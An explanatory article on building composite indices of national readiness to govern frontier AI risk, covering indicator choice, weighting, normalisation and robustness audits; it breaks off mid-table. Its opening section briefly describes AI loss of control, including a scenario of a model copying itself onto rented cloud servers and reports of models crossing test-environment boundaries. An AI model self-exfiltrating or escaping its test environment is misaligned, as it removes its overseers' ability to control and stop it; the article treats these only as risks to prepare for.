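# Composite indicators of national readiness to govern frontier AI risk

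## What a national readiness score for frontier AI risk would measure

A composite indicator, or index, is a single score that combines several measurements. For example, the United Nations' Human Development Index rates countries on income, schooling and life expectancy. Several organisations now publish indices of how well countries can put artificial intelligence (AI) to use. An index of readiness to govern frontier AI risk would instead rate how prepared a country is to prevent, detect and respond to the dangers of the most capable AI systems. It might be a weighted combination of the strength of a country's institutions, the skills of its people, and the computing power and industry within its borders. Researchers disagree about whether such a score would be informative, partly because they disagree about what it would measure.

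### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable current AI models, together with the agents and other systems built on them. An agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, mostly without human intervention. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines the term without a fixed threshold of model size or compute (the processing power that trains and runs a model). The frontier therefore moves as AI advances, and a country's readiness for it can fall even if nothing in the country changes.

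The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes a preview model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. Defenders can use the same skill to find and patch such flaws.

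Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control. Unreliability becomes a public problem once hospitals, banks or power grids depend on AI. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a 2025 finding by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, that a few companies supply the chips, cloud services and models behind generative AI, so one outage could hit many banks at once. Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. The evidence for this is thinner and comes mostly from tests, although in a few cases models crossed the intended boundaries of a test environment and affected real systems. Systemic risks, such as effects on employment, build up over years. They need labour and education policy more than an emergency response, and they fit a readiness score least well.

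To govern such risks, a state needs rules that bind developers, people who can test models, a way to watch what models do after release, a plan for incidents, and working ties with other states. These are hard to put in place. The United Nations panel reports that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. The producer of an open-weight model, which anybody can download, cannot see how people use it afterwards. International cooperation is also limited. The panel cites a count by the UN's trade and development agency that 118 countries have no part in the main international discussions of AI governance.

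*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these demands with a scenario in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud servers. A country would need someone to notice, an agency to take charge, and a law that let the agency order the cloud company to shut the servers down. Recent legislation relies on these already being in place. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which will apply from January 2027, require large developers to report serious incidents. A report achieves little unless someone who receives it can trace the problem, contain it and repair the damage.

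### Readiness and its neighbours

Governance readiness is a country's capacity, before anything has gone wrong, to prevent, detect and respond to frontier AI risks. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define it similarly but count only arrangements that outsiders can verify, which would exclude a classified emergency plan. An index that confuses readiness with related concepts will give high scores to the wrong countries.

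| Notion | What it describes | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | What a country's companies and laboratories can build | Number of leading models |
| Adoption readiness | How easily its government and firms can put AI to use | Broadband, digital skills, a national AI strategy |
| Exposure | How much of national life a harmful or failing system could reach | Share of banks or hospitals that rely on AI services |
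| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make a given shock do more harm | Poor population health, weak public services |
| Governance readiness | Ability to prevent, detect and respond | Inspection powers, testing staff, a rehearsed incident plan |
| Performance | What the country achieved once the event came | Time to containment, losses |

Adoption readiness is the concept most easily confused with governance readiness, because its publishers use the same vocabulary. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) distinguishes "readiness", the capacity to adopt AI, from "preparedness", the capacity to adapt to the disruption that follows. Governance readiness is different from both. The consultancy Oxford Insights rates whether a government could deploy AI in its services, and the International Monetary Fund rates how well an economy could adjust to AI, but neither set out to rate whether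 an agency could halt a dangerous model. A country can even improve on adoption without improving on governance. If it moves its hospitals and banks onto AI quickly, it becomes more exposed, while the number of people able to inspect the systems may stay the same.

The line between readiness and vulnerability is blurrier. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) borrows from research on natural disasters and sorts indicators into three groups: vulnerability, coping capacity (the resources for absorbing a shock and recovering from it) and adaptive capacity (longer-term measures that lower the risk). Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability and coping capacity may overlap. They list a health system's ordinary capacity under vulnerability and emergency health services under coping capacity, though the same hospital provides both. They considered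 a cleaner definition of vulnerability, the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, but rejected it because it would be hard to measure. Anyone who builds a readiness score must also decide how to classify hospitals, and that choice will raise or lower the scores of countries with good ones.

Performance differs from readiness because a state may prepare well for the wrong event. Pandemic influenza topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha and colleagues recount, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that spreads from people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. Performance also depends on luck, since a poorly prepared country that meets a mild shock can look better than a well-prepared one that meets a severe shock.

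### Indicators and three kinds of capacity

Nobody can observe readiness directly, so a score relies on indicators, which are measured facts or ratings that stand in for it. Gandhi and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the designer defines the outcome of interest and the hidden qualities that should influence it, then looks for something countable that goes along with each quality. Their example is the number of people in a country who use GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which could stand in for its supply of cybersecurity professionals. That figure is easy to get, but it includes students and hobbyists and would miss government specialists who never post code in public.

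Designers group indicators into pillars. Institutional capacity means the laws, agencies, powers and procedures through which a state governs, and its ability to use them. Human capacity means the skills of the population and, more narrowly, the specialists a government can put to work. Productive capacity means the compute, chips, models, energy and investment a country uses to build and run AI. The UN panel similarly separates infrastructure, talent and governance. It adds that they affect one another, since a country without its own infrastructure or testing capacity may find it harder to keep its talent or influence global standards.

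In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum,

*R* = *w*₁*I* + *w*₂*H* + *w*₃*P*,

where *I*, *H* and *P* are a country's marks for institutional, human and productive capacity on a common scale, say 0 to 100, and the weights *w* add up to one. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a country with marks of 35, 50 and 90 scores 56. So does a country with marks of 80, 60 and 20.

### Three imagined countries

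One of those sets of marks could belong to a country that hosts a frontier developer but has weak regulators, and the other to a country that imports all its models but has an excellent civil service. Whether their equal scores mean equal readiness depends on what each could do about the escaped model in the scenario above. A third country, home to a company essential to the world's chip production, would be even harder to compare with them.

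The host country has the most direct means of control. Its courts can reach the developer's offices and staff, and perhaps its servers. The government can demand tests before release, send inspectors and order a shutdown. Mengesha and colleagues observe that a government can cut off compute more easily when the compute is in its own territory. Yet private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the UN panel, so firms make the decisions about safeguards and release, and the host's powers are of little use without staff who can check what the firms tell them. The host also has a reason to be lenient, since the developer brings in tax revenue, jobs and prestige.

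The UN panel names ASML, the European maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC, the East Asian company that manufactures the chips, as firms at steps in the supply chain where one provider has 80% or more of the world market. A government with authority over such a firm can slow the training of future models anywhere by refusing export licences, but it can do next to nothing about a model already running on chips sold two years ago. It may learn from equipment orders who is planning a large data centre, but not what a model can do. Its readiness depends largely on a competent licensing office and good intelligence about customers.

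Most countries resemble the importer. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries. The importer buys access over the internet or downloads open-weight models. It cannot inspect a closed model and has little say in how the developer trains it. It can try to prevent harm only through procurement terms, conditions on use in sensitive sectors, and joint pressure with other states. It can still prepare for damage by patching its networks quickly, keeping manual fallbacks in hospitals and banks, and deciding in advance whom to call at the developer and in the host country's government.

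All three share the aims of prevention, detection and response, but the work involved is quite different, and so is the significance of a given indicator. For example, the host could shut down a large domestic data centre, but an escaped model could also run there. In the importer, the data centre may belong to a foreign company that takes its orders from abroad.

A designer could respond by marking every country against the same full list of functions. The importer would then lose marks for lacking powers over developers even though it has no developers, and the index would come close to ranking countries by their leverage over the AI industry. Or the designer could mark each country on what is possible from its position. That is fairer and more useful to the importer's own ministers, but a 70 for the importer and a 70 for the host would be on different scales, so ranking them together would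 make little sense.

There is some evidence that readiness has a common core across countries. Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) draws on more than 50 interviews with officials, regulators, civil society and industry in Australia, Brussels, Canada, France, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and concludes that readiness follows a pattern consistent enough to assess across jurisdictions. But all six places are rich, and the sample leaves out the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Fathom, an American non-profit, also campaigns for independent verification of AI systems, and it studied readiness for that. Separate support comes from Mengesha and colleagues, who rated how much various government functions would help across a range of imagined AI crises. Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting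 jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried, and a country that imports its AI can do both. However, they rated only 13 of 65 functions, none more than twice, and treat the ranking as tentative.

### The argument for a weighted score

The case for adding up institutional, human and productive capacity into one number rests on six premises. A sceptic can accept some and reject others, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

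1. Capacity matters to outcomes. A state with better agencies, more specialists and more technical means will, other things being equal, handle a frontier AI emergency better. The relevant evidence compares countries that met the same shock with different means, after allowing for wealth and exposure. For now it has to come mainly from pandemics, financial crises and cyberattacks, so someone must also argue that the lesson carries over to AI. Mengesha and colleagues cite a Chatham House study that found that the response networks in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19 formed during the crisis and not before it. That may mean that states can improvise more than the premise allows, or that they paid dearly for having to.

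2. Capacity shows in indicators that an outsider can observe. Here the useful evidence sets an indicator beside a closer look at the thing itself, through audits, staff surveys or exercises: does the country with a published incident plan have anyone who has practised it? Data may also simply be missing. When Gandhi and colleagues tried their framework on Australia, they found no cybersecurity index with usable detail and had trouble getting recent figures. They left loss of control out of the framework altogether, because the definitions were not yet good enough to support an assessment.

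3. The indicators fit one scale. This is partly a conceptual matter, since somebody has to say what zero and full marks would be, and partly a statistical one, about whether indicators within a pillar rise and fall together. The Australian trial ran into the conceptual side. Without an agreed picture of adequate resilience, the team could not tell whether Australia's results were good enough, and many of its sources were themselves rankings, which show only how a country compares with others.

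4. Weights can express how much each capacity matters. Expert judgement can supply weights, and sensitivity analysis, which recomputes the score under other reasonable choices, shows how far ranks depend on them. There is also the question of whether strength in one place makes up for weakness in another, which any weighted sum assumes. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated functions at once, with no substitute for any of them. They prefer sets of conditions to a total for that sort of reason, though they admit that giving everything equal weight is a choice as well.

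5. Capacity inside a country is available to its government. The productive pillar depends on this premise more than the others do, because companies own most of the data centres, chips and models. What counts is usable capacity, the part that a government could draw on or direct when it needed to, and the evidence is legal and historical: statutes, emergency powers, contracts, and records of how long a government took to use them. Expert ratings offer a weaker kind of evidence. Mengesha and colleagues judged functions that act on new private infrastructure, such as AI data centres and models, to be less available at short notice than others, and they assumed a generally competent government when they did so.

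6. A higher score means better handling of a crisis. Capacity might matter a great deal while the score measures it badly, so evidence for the opening premise does not settle this one. The direct test takes scores from before a crisis and compares them with how countries then fared. Frontier AI has not yet put any country through the kind of national emergency that such a score is for, and the nearest substitutes are preparedness scores from other fields that later met a real event, and exercises in which officials have to find and stop a simulated runaway model against the clock.

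## How indicators are combined into one score

Combining a country's scores for institutional, human and productive capacity into one score involves choosing indicators, filling gaps in the data, converting everything to a common scale (normalisation) and deciding how much weight each part gets. The usual guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its ten steps also include defining the concept, aggregating the scores and testing the robustness of the result. The handbook compares an index to a mathematical model, because its quality depends more on the modeller's skill than on any agreed set of rules, and its use is justified by its fitness for purpose and acceptance by peers.

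The Global Index on Responsible AI is a useful example of these steps because its makers have published nearly all of its methodology. The Global Center on AI Governance, in South Africa, released the second edition in 2026. It scores 135 countries on how far they govern AI in ways that respect human rights. It does not measure readiness for frontier AI risk, since it has no indicator of compute and does not assess AI companies, but an index that did would face the same choices. *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) sets out its 38 indicators. Thirty-seven are arranged in a grid of five dimensions (such as trust and safety, or labour and skills) by three pillars: 17 on AI policy, 5 on the engagement of civil society organisations and 15 on enabling conditions such as cybersecurity and the rule of law. The remaining indicator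 counts cases in which a government deployed AI that poses an unacceptable risk to people's rights.

### From a definition to a full table of data

The OECD advises designers to start from what they want to measure, regardless of what data exist. They also have to decide whether the index measures inputs, processes or outputs. The OECD gives the example of an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products. If the index is meant to measure innovation performance, it should count only the products. For readiness, the budget of a government's AI testing team is an input, and the number of models it examined before release is an output. Readiness is a capacity, so it is reasonable to include inputs. But an index that includes both counts the same team twice, and one that includes only the budget gives credit for spending that may have achieved nothing.

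The Global Index mainly covers the laws, strategies, programmes and consultations that governments have put in place. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure whether these achieve their aims. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of about 35 out of 100, and evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of cases where a framework was active. Counting frameworks alone would have made governments look much better prepared, since 126 of the 135 had made some commitment.

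Another early decision is whether to adjust for country size. The OECD recommends dividing indicators by population, income or something similar so that large and small countries compare fairly. This may not be right for frontier AI. A small state with one very large data centre might rank first in compute per head, but the chance that an escaped model is running on its territory depends on its total compute.

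Some data will be missing, and how much this distorts the score depends on the reason. The OECD distinguishes values missing completely at random, values whose absence depends on other variables in the data, and values whose absence depends on the value itself, as when rich households decline to report their income. The third pattern is the one to expect in readiness data, and no statistical test can detect it. For example, a government may publish no incident plan because it has none or because the plan is classified. The designer can drop a country with missing values, fill each gap with one estimate, or fill it with several estimates to show the uncertainty.

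The Global Index takes its 15 enabling conditions from outside datasets, which cover 96 per cent of countries on average. When a value was missing and the same source had no older figure, the team generally used the mean of countries in the same region and income group. Most gaps were in a few places. Palestine lacked 8 of the 15 values, Kosovo 7, and Antigua and Barbuda 5. When the index's auditors replaced the estimates with zeros, most countries' ranks barely changed, but Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each moved ten or more places. They could not rule out that the method of filling gaps, rather than conditions in the country, had determined those two ranks.

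### One scale for every indicator

The commonest way to make units comparable is min-max scaling,

*s* = 100 × (*x* − *m*) / (*M* − *m*),

where *x* is the country's raw value, *m* the lowest value in the group and *M* the highest. The worst country gets 0, the best gets 100, and the others fall in between in proportion.

Min-max scaling works badly when one country is far ahead. Suppose three countries have 100, 10 and 1 units of compute. Their scores are 100, 9 and 0, so the second and third countries are only nine points apart even though one has ten times as much compute as the other. If the designer takes logarithms first, so that equal ratios become equal distances, the scores are 100, 50 and 0. Real compute data are about as lopsided as this example. If the lowest country has no compute, min-max scaling of the national shares given earlier would give the United States 100, China 20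 and every other country at most about 13.

The choice between the two scales depends on what compute is meant to represent, which the data alone cannot settle. If it represents how much of the world's AI training a government could reach with an order, the linear scale is reasonable, because 100 units cover ten times as much training as 10. If it represents the means to test models in a public laboratory, the first few units matter most, and a logarithmic scale fits better. The United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, the worked example in the OECD handbook, used logarithms of telephones and electricity use for a similar reason, since both matter most in the early stages of technological progress.

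Min-max scaling also makes every country's mark depend on the leader's value. If the leader doubles its compute from 100 to 200, the middle country's mark falls from 9 to 4.5 on the linear scale and from 50 to 43 on the logarithmic one, even though its own compute has not changed. Designers who want to track countries over time can fix the end points in advance. The Global Index does this for policy, where each indicator runs from 0 to a theoretical maximum of 22, but for outside datasets it uses the lowest and highest values in the sample.

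An alternative is to subtract each indicator's mean and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. This gives all indicators the same spread, but extreme values have more effect, and the resulting values shift from year to year as the mean and standard deviation change. Replacing values with ranks removes the effect of outliers but discards the distances between countries.

Designers also make choices of scale earlier, when they turn a law into a number. In the Global Index, 16 of the 22 points for each policy indicator go to a government's documents and 6 to its programmes. Up to 12 of those 16 depend on the type of document, with a guideline earning 7 and a draft 1. Having an implementing body, a plan, a budget and monitoring adds at most 1 point altogether. A country with the strongest type of document, broad in scope and written after consultation, but with no implementing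 body, monitoring or programmes, could collect 15 points, which is 68 on the scale of 100. Few readers of a ranking will look up these values, but they affect the result just as the announced weights do.

### Adding, multiplying and compensation

With all marks on one scale, the designer can add or multiply. The weighted arithmetic mean is the sum already introduced, *R* = *w*₁*I* + *w*₂*H* + *w*₃*P*. The weighted geometric mean raises each mark to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

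*G* = *I*^*w*₁ × *H*^*w*₂ × *P*^*w*₃.

With three equal weights, this is the cube root of the product. Three invented countries show how much depends on the choice.

| Country | Institutional | Human | Productive | Arithmetic mean, equal weights | Geometric mean, equal weights | Arithmetic mean, weights of 50, 25 and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60.0 | 54.5 | **67.5** |
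| B | 55 | 60 | 65 | 60.0 | **59.9** | 58.8 |
| C | 30 | 60 | 95 | **61.7** | 55.5 | 53.8 |

Countries A, B and C each rank first under one of three formulas applied to the same data. C ranks first on the plain average because its three marks add up to 185, while A's and B's each add up to 180. B ranks first on the geometric mean because its marks are the most even. A ranks first when institutions get half the weight, because that is its best pillar. All three formulas are defensible, so each government could cite the one that puts its country first.

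The arithmetic mean is fully compensatory, meaning that strength in one pillar makes up for weakness in another at a constant rate. With equal weights, C's 65-point lead over A in productive capacity more than cancels its 60-point deficit in institutions. Whether that is sensible depends on how well data centres can do the work of a regulator. They can do some of it, since a government with its own compute can test models itself, but compute can't give an agency the legal power to order a shutdown.

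Under a geometric mean, the lower a country's weak mark, the more its other marks must rise to make up for each further point lost. Country A's productive mark is a third of its institutional one, so one more productive point would add about 0.6 to its score and one more institutional point about 0.2. The OECD points out that this gives a government more reason to work on its weakest area.

However, a country's weakest area may be the wrong one to work on. Suppose a country imports all its AI and has a productive mark of 2 and marks of 60 in the other two areas. Its geometric mean is 19.3. Building an excellent regulator, which raised its institutional mark to 90, would add 2.8 points. Spending the same money on a few data centres, which raised its productive mark to 10, would add 13.7. With an arithmetic mean, the regulator would add 10 points and the data centres 2.7. The regulator is probably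 the better purchase for this country, so here the cruder arithmetic mean ranks the two options better. A productive mark of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the country's institutions were like.

The United Nations switched the Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) calculated the trade-off this implied between life expectancy and income. In Zimbabwe, the lowest-scoring country, an extra year of life expectancy added as much to the country's score as about 50 cents of annual income per person. In the richest countries, it added as much as almost $9,000. Zimbabwe's income was so low that it would have needed a life expectancy of more than 150 years to catch up with the second-lowest country.

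Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi, from the team behind the 2010 index, replied that it was never a complete measure of welfare, so nobody should infer prices from it. They attributed the pattern to the index giving less weight to each extra dollar as income rises. Ravallion answered that the tiny weight on life in poor countries mattered just as much, and that an index has trade-offs whatever its intended use. Ravallion's argument is stronger, because an official who wants a higher score will respond to the trade-offs in the formula, including unintended ones.

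### Why a weight is not importance

An indicator with a weight of 20 per cent usually does not make up a fifth of the result, although readers will probably assume that it does. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) explains why. An indicator affects a ranking only to the extent that countries differ on it. In the table above, human capacity has a third of the weight in two of the columns, but it has no influence on the order of the three countries because they all score 60 on it.

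The measure that Paruolo and colleagues propose is the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if one could hold an indicator fixed. When the relationship is linear, this equals the squared correlation between the indicator and the index. They imagine a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, each with a weight of one third. If the three are unrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the other two have a variance of 1, publications account for 78 per cent of the variance in the total and the other two for 11 per cent each. (The paper prints 1.6 per cent for these two, but the arithmetic gives one ninth.)

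The dean can correct for this by rescaling every indicator to the same variance, but correlations between indicators also affect how much each one counts. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, holding publications constant would remove 23 per cent of the variance in the total score, while holding either of the others constant would remove 66 per cent. (These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100.) A member of staff could fairly complain that research counts for too little, even though the formula seems to treat all three alike.

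The same could easily happen to a readiness score. Institutional quality and general skills both tend to rise with national wealth, while a country's compute depends more on where a few companies have chosen to build. If the three pillars had equal weights and equal variances, the total would therefore mostly follow institutions and skills. If raw compute were scored by min-max scaling, a handful of countries would score far above the rest on the productive pillar, which would then barely affect how the others rank.

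Paruolo and colleagues checked six published indices. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the four weights ranged from 11 to 33 per cent, but fixing any one of the indicators would have cut the variance in scores by roughly 80 per cent. The indicators were so strongly correlated that the weights made almost no difference. In the Sustainable Society Index, two pillars each had a weight of two sevenths. Fixing the pillar on the use of resources would have removed about two thirds of the variance, while fixing the "sustainable world" pillar would have removed 9 per cent, because some of the pillars were negatively correlated.

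Designers can't always fix the mismatch between a component's stated and actual importance by adjusting the weights. The team calculated the weights that would give each component its stated importance in the five indices that used arithmetic means. In four of them, some of the required weights were negative, so no acceptable set of weights would have worked.

Weights set the exact rate at which points on one component offset points on another. With weights of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, one institutional point offsets two productive points, and the designer has to defend that rate.

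### Where weights come from

Most indices use equal weights, which look neutral and are easy to explain, but the OECD warns that they can hide the absence of any statistical or empirical basis. Equally weighted indicators can also give some topics more weight than others. If ten of twelve indicators are about institutions and two are about compute, institutions get five sixths of the total weight. Giving each pillar its own weight prevents this, which is why the Global Index averages the indicators inside each cell of its grid before combining the cells, and then gives its five dimensions equal weight.

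Experts can set weights by dividing, say, 100 points among the indicators. The OECD thinks this works for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because people cannot consider more trade-offs than that at once. The core team of the Global Index ran such an exercise for its first edition, which gave 80 per cent of the weight to government frameworks and actions and 20 per cent to the work of others, such as civil society organisations. When the team restructured the index, it kept the judgement that government is the main driver of responsible AI, and settled on 60 per cent for AI policy, 30 per cent for enabling conditions and 10 per cent for civil society.

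Civil society gets a weight of 10 per cent, partly because its influence on policy is indirect and partly because the data on it are patchier and harder to compare between countries. Giving less weight to weaker data makes statistical sense, but readers of the index will take the low weight as a judgement about civil society. The OECD notes that weighting by data quality favours whatever is easy to measure. In a readiness index, this could well mean giving too little weight to usable capacity, which is among the hardest things to observe.

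Statistical methods derive the weights from the data. Principal components analysis looks for combinations of indicators that rise and fall together, and gives little weight to an indicator that moves on its own. Ravallion accepts this only where all the indicators stand for the same hidden quality, because agreement among them is then a sign of accuracy. That assumption is doubtful for readiness, since a country could need both a competent export licensing office and hospitals that keep manual fallbacks, and the two may be unrelated. Another technique, "benefit of the doubt", lets the weights vary by country to reflect national priorities. This is lenient, but it means countries are no longer scored with the same formula.

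Ravallion also suggests basing the weights on outcomes. If an index of business regulation exists because regulation affects growth, its makers could estimate how strongly each component has influenced growth and weight it accordingly. This would be the best basis for weighting a readiness score too, but there is no record of frontier AI emergencies to estimate from.

### "Mashup" indices

More broadly, Ravallion criticizes what he calls "mashup indices", whose makers are free to choose both the components and the weights, constrained only by the available data. He contrasts them with gross domestic product, which also adds up unlike things but uses market prices as weights and has decades of economic theory behind its method. He argues that the makers of mashup indices often fail to be clear about the concept, be open about the trade-offs, test for robustness, or explain what a policymaker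 should do with the result.

No market sets how many inspectors a chip is worth, so the designer of a readiness index has to choose an exchange rate. That rate is usually hard to find because the published weights apply to normalised scores rather than to the original quantities. Suppose an index gives equal weight to compute, on a scale from 0 to 100 units, and to AI inspectors, on a scale from 0 to 500 people. One unit of compute is then worth five inspectors. If the leading country reaches 200 units next year and the designers extend the compute scale to match, one unit is worth two and a half inspectors. The update doubles the value of an inspector relative to compute, even though nobody decided that it should.

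He prefers a dashboard instead, which keeps the components separate. A government with a low total has to look at the components anyway to find out what to fix.

In defence of composite indices, Alkire's *Measures of Human Development* explains that institutions make them to get policymakers' attention, expose poor performance and encourage change. A list of 38 separate indicators is unlikely to do that as well as a single rank. The OECD argues that an index can be valid without an objective way to set weights, as long as the process is transparent and the designers test whether the model meets their stated goal. This is partly fair, but making an arbitrary choice transparent does not make it less arbitrary.

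Some recent evidence also suggests that a crude total can beat a well-founded but narrow measure. Decerf, Ferrando and Menyhert (2026), in *Multidimensional Poverty*, studied what to do when one survey records income and another records health or schooling, so the overlap between the two kinds of deprivation is unknown. They used six countries with data on both for the same households, among them Brazil, Ethiopia and Ghana, to calculate an ideal measure and see which shortcut came closest to it. Weighted sums of the two poverty rates, which are mashups in Ravallion's sense, did better than either rate alone. Their own method, which assumes a fixed overlap between the two groups of poor people, usually did slightly better still. They conclude that weak theory is not enough reason to discard a mashup in favour of a measure that leaves out a whole dimension.

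By analogy, an index that measures human capacity poorly might be better than one that ignores it. But Decerf and colleagues could say which measure was closest only because they had the ideal measure to compare them with. Readiness has no such benchmark, and the dashboard Ravallion wants does not leave out any dimension.

### Ranking without trade-offs

Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo, who both worked on the OECD handbook, also object to weighted means because designers choose weights to express importance, but any arithmetic or geometric mean uses them to set how much of a gain on one indicator makes up for a loss on another. For weights to express importance, the method must not let indicators make up for each other at all. The OECD considers this necessary when an index combines very different goals that are equally legitimate, for example when an analyst holds that economic growth cannot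 make up for environmental damage.

One way to combine indicators is to compare countries in pairs. Each country in a pair gets the total weight of the indicators on which it does better. The final ranking is the one, out of all possible rankings of the countries, with the most support from these comparisons. The size of a lead does not matter, so an enormous surplus on one indicator cannot make up for a deficit on another.

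In a comparison of countries A, B and C, institutions have a weight of 50 per cent, and productive capacity and human capacity have 25 per cent each. A beats B on institutions, loses on productive capacity and ties on human capacity. If countries split the weight of a tie equally, A wins by 62.5 to 37.5. A beats C by the same margin, and B beats C, so the ranking is A, B, C. With equal weights, every comparison is a draw and the method gives no ranking. That is a fairly accurate description of three countries with such different strengths, though critics might call it a failure.

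The method discards information, since C's lead over B in productive capacity would count the same if it were 1 point instead of 30. The number of possible orders also grows very fast, from 6 for three countries to a 231-digit number for 135, so a large index has to use shortcuts. The majority of the weight still prevails, so A beats B in the example although A's productive mark is less than half as high as B's. Comparing pairs also fails to capture readiness if it requires a minimum of several things at once, as in the loss-of-control scenarios that needed 12 of 13 functions. One alternative is to score each country by its weakest mark, which Segura and Moya proposed for human development, according to Ravallion. This gives A 30, B 55 and C 30. Another is to set minimum thresholds, which is the idea behind rule-based tiers that sort countries into levels without a total score.

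The Global Index keeps its arithmetic means but adds a partial safeguard to stop good marks elsewhere from fully offsetting misuse of AI. After calculating the total, the team reduces it for governments with documented cases of deploying AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring or certain kinds of biometric surveillance. The reduction is 4 per cent for one case, 7 for two, 9 for three and 10 for four or more, and it affected 35 of the 135 countries. The penalty is mild. A country with a raw score of 70 and four documented cases would still score 63, far above the average of 35. Only public cases can be counted, and Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that evidence may be scarce where civil society is weak or information is restricted. Some of the worst offenders may therefore escape the penalty.

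### How far the ranks move

Because many choices of method are defensible, a designer should recompute the index under many combinations of them. Uncertainty analysis measures how much each country's rank varies across these combinations, and sensitivity analysis, in the strict sense, identifies which choices cause the variation.

An independent audit of this kind tested the Global Index with a tool from the Joint Research Centre. The auditors combined seven ways of normalising the data, three sets of weights (official, equal, and random within set limits) and two ways of averaging the pillars (arithmetic and geometric). To these 42 versions they added four that work directly from countries' ranks on each indicator and one that compares countries in pairs, for a total of 47.

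Ranks varied least at the top and bottom of the table, and those in the middle are much less certain than they look without their intervals. Norway came first in every version used for the published intervals. In the versions with linear scaling, 33 per cent of countries moved by five places or fewer and 65 per cent by ten or fewer. The United States ranked 27th, with an interval from 21 to 33. China ranked 42nd, with an interval from 40 to 72, and South Africa 77th, with an interval from 48 to 79.

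The normalisation method made little difference as long as the auditors kept the arithmetic mean. Changing the weights mattered more, especially switching from the official weights to equal ones. Methods that use only ranks had a larger effect still, and geometric means and pairwise comparisons of countries had the largest. Adeleke and colleagues explain that a geometric mean is very sensitive to zeros, which many countries have on the survey indicators.

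The published intervals are narrower than they could be because they come from only 15 of the 47 versions, those with linear scaling and arithmetic means, and exclude each country's highest and lowest rank among these. The team chose these versions because they respect the index's own design and are easier to interpret. That is fair if one accepts the design, but perhaps its most debatable part is the assumption that strength in one pillar should compensate for weakness in another, and the intervals don't test that assumption. Even the geometric versions penalized uneven scores less than a plain geometric mean would, because the auditors added 50 to every pillar score before multiplying and subtracted 50 afterwards to handle zeros. For country A, that adjustment would cut the loss from its uneven marks from 5.5 points to 2.8.

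Single indicators had much less influence. When the auditors left them out one at a time, the largest effect came from removing the share of electricity from low-carbon sources, which changed countries' ranks by a total of 34 places. That indicator has very little to do with frontier AI risk.

Many publishers report a simpler measure, the correlation between the official ranking and an alternative, but highly correlated rankings can still differ in ways that matter. Ravallion gives the example of the World Bank's ratings of poor countries' policies and institutions, which have one version with equal weights and another that gives 68 per cent of the weight to governance. Across 77 countries, the two versions have a correlation of 0.96. But under the Bank's formula for cheap loans, a score 1 per cent higher raises a country's allocation per person by about 5 per cent. Ravallion estimates that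 switching from equal weights to the governance-heavy ones raised the allocation of 16 countries by at least 20 per cent and cut that of 15 others by at least as much.

Ravallion also reports a study by Høyland, Moene and Willumsen, who estimated the uncertainty in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. Georgia ranked 18th, but the data were compatible with any rank from 11th to 59th. They recommend that publishers stop printing exact ranks and sort countries into a few groups that the data reliably separate.

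## Institutional capacity and governance indicators

An index can use two kinds of data for its institutional pillar. General measures of state capacity rate how well a government works overall. They have a long history and published margins of error, but they are not specific to AI. AI-specific indicators record a country's AI laws, strategies and agencies. Most of these count documents, which are weak evidence of what a government could make a company do.

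### The Worldwide Governance Indicators

The best-known general measures are the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which began in 1999 and cover more than 200 economies. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe the latest method in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*. They define governance as "the traditions and institutions by which authority in a country is exercised" and score six dimensions of it separately. The World Bank did not design the indicators for AI, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

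| Dimension | What people are rating | Possible bearing on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and accountability | Whether citizens can choose their government and get information about it | An AI incident is harder to hide |
| Political stability | Whether anyone is likely to overthrow or destabilise the government | Emergency plans and the people who know them stay in place |
| Government effectiveness | The quality of public services, the civil service and policy | The state can run a response |
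| Regulatory quality | Whether regulation promotes private sector development | Unclear |
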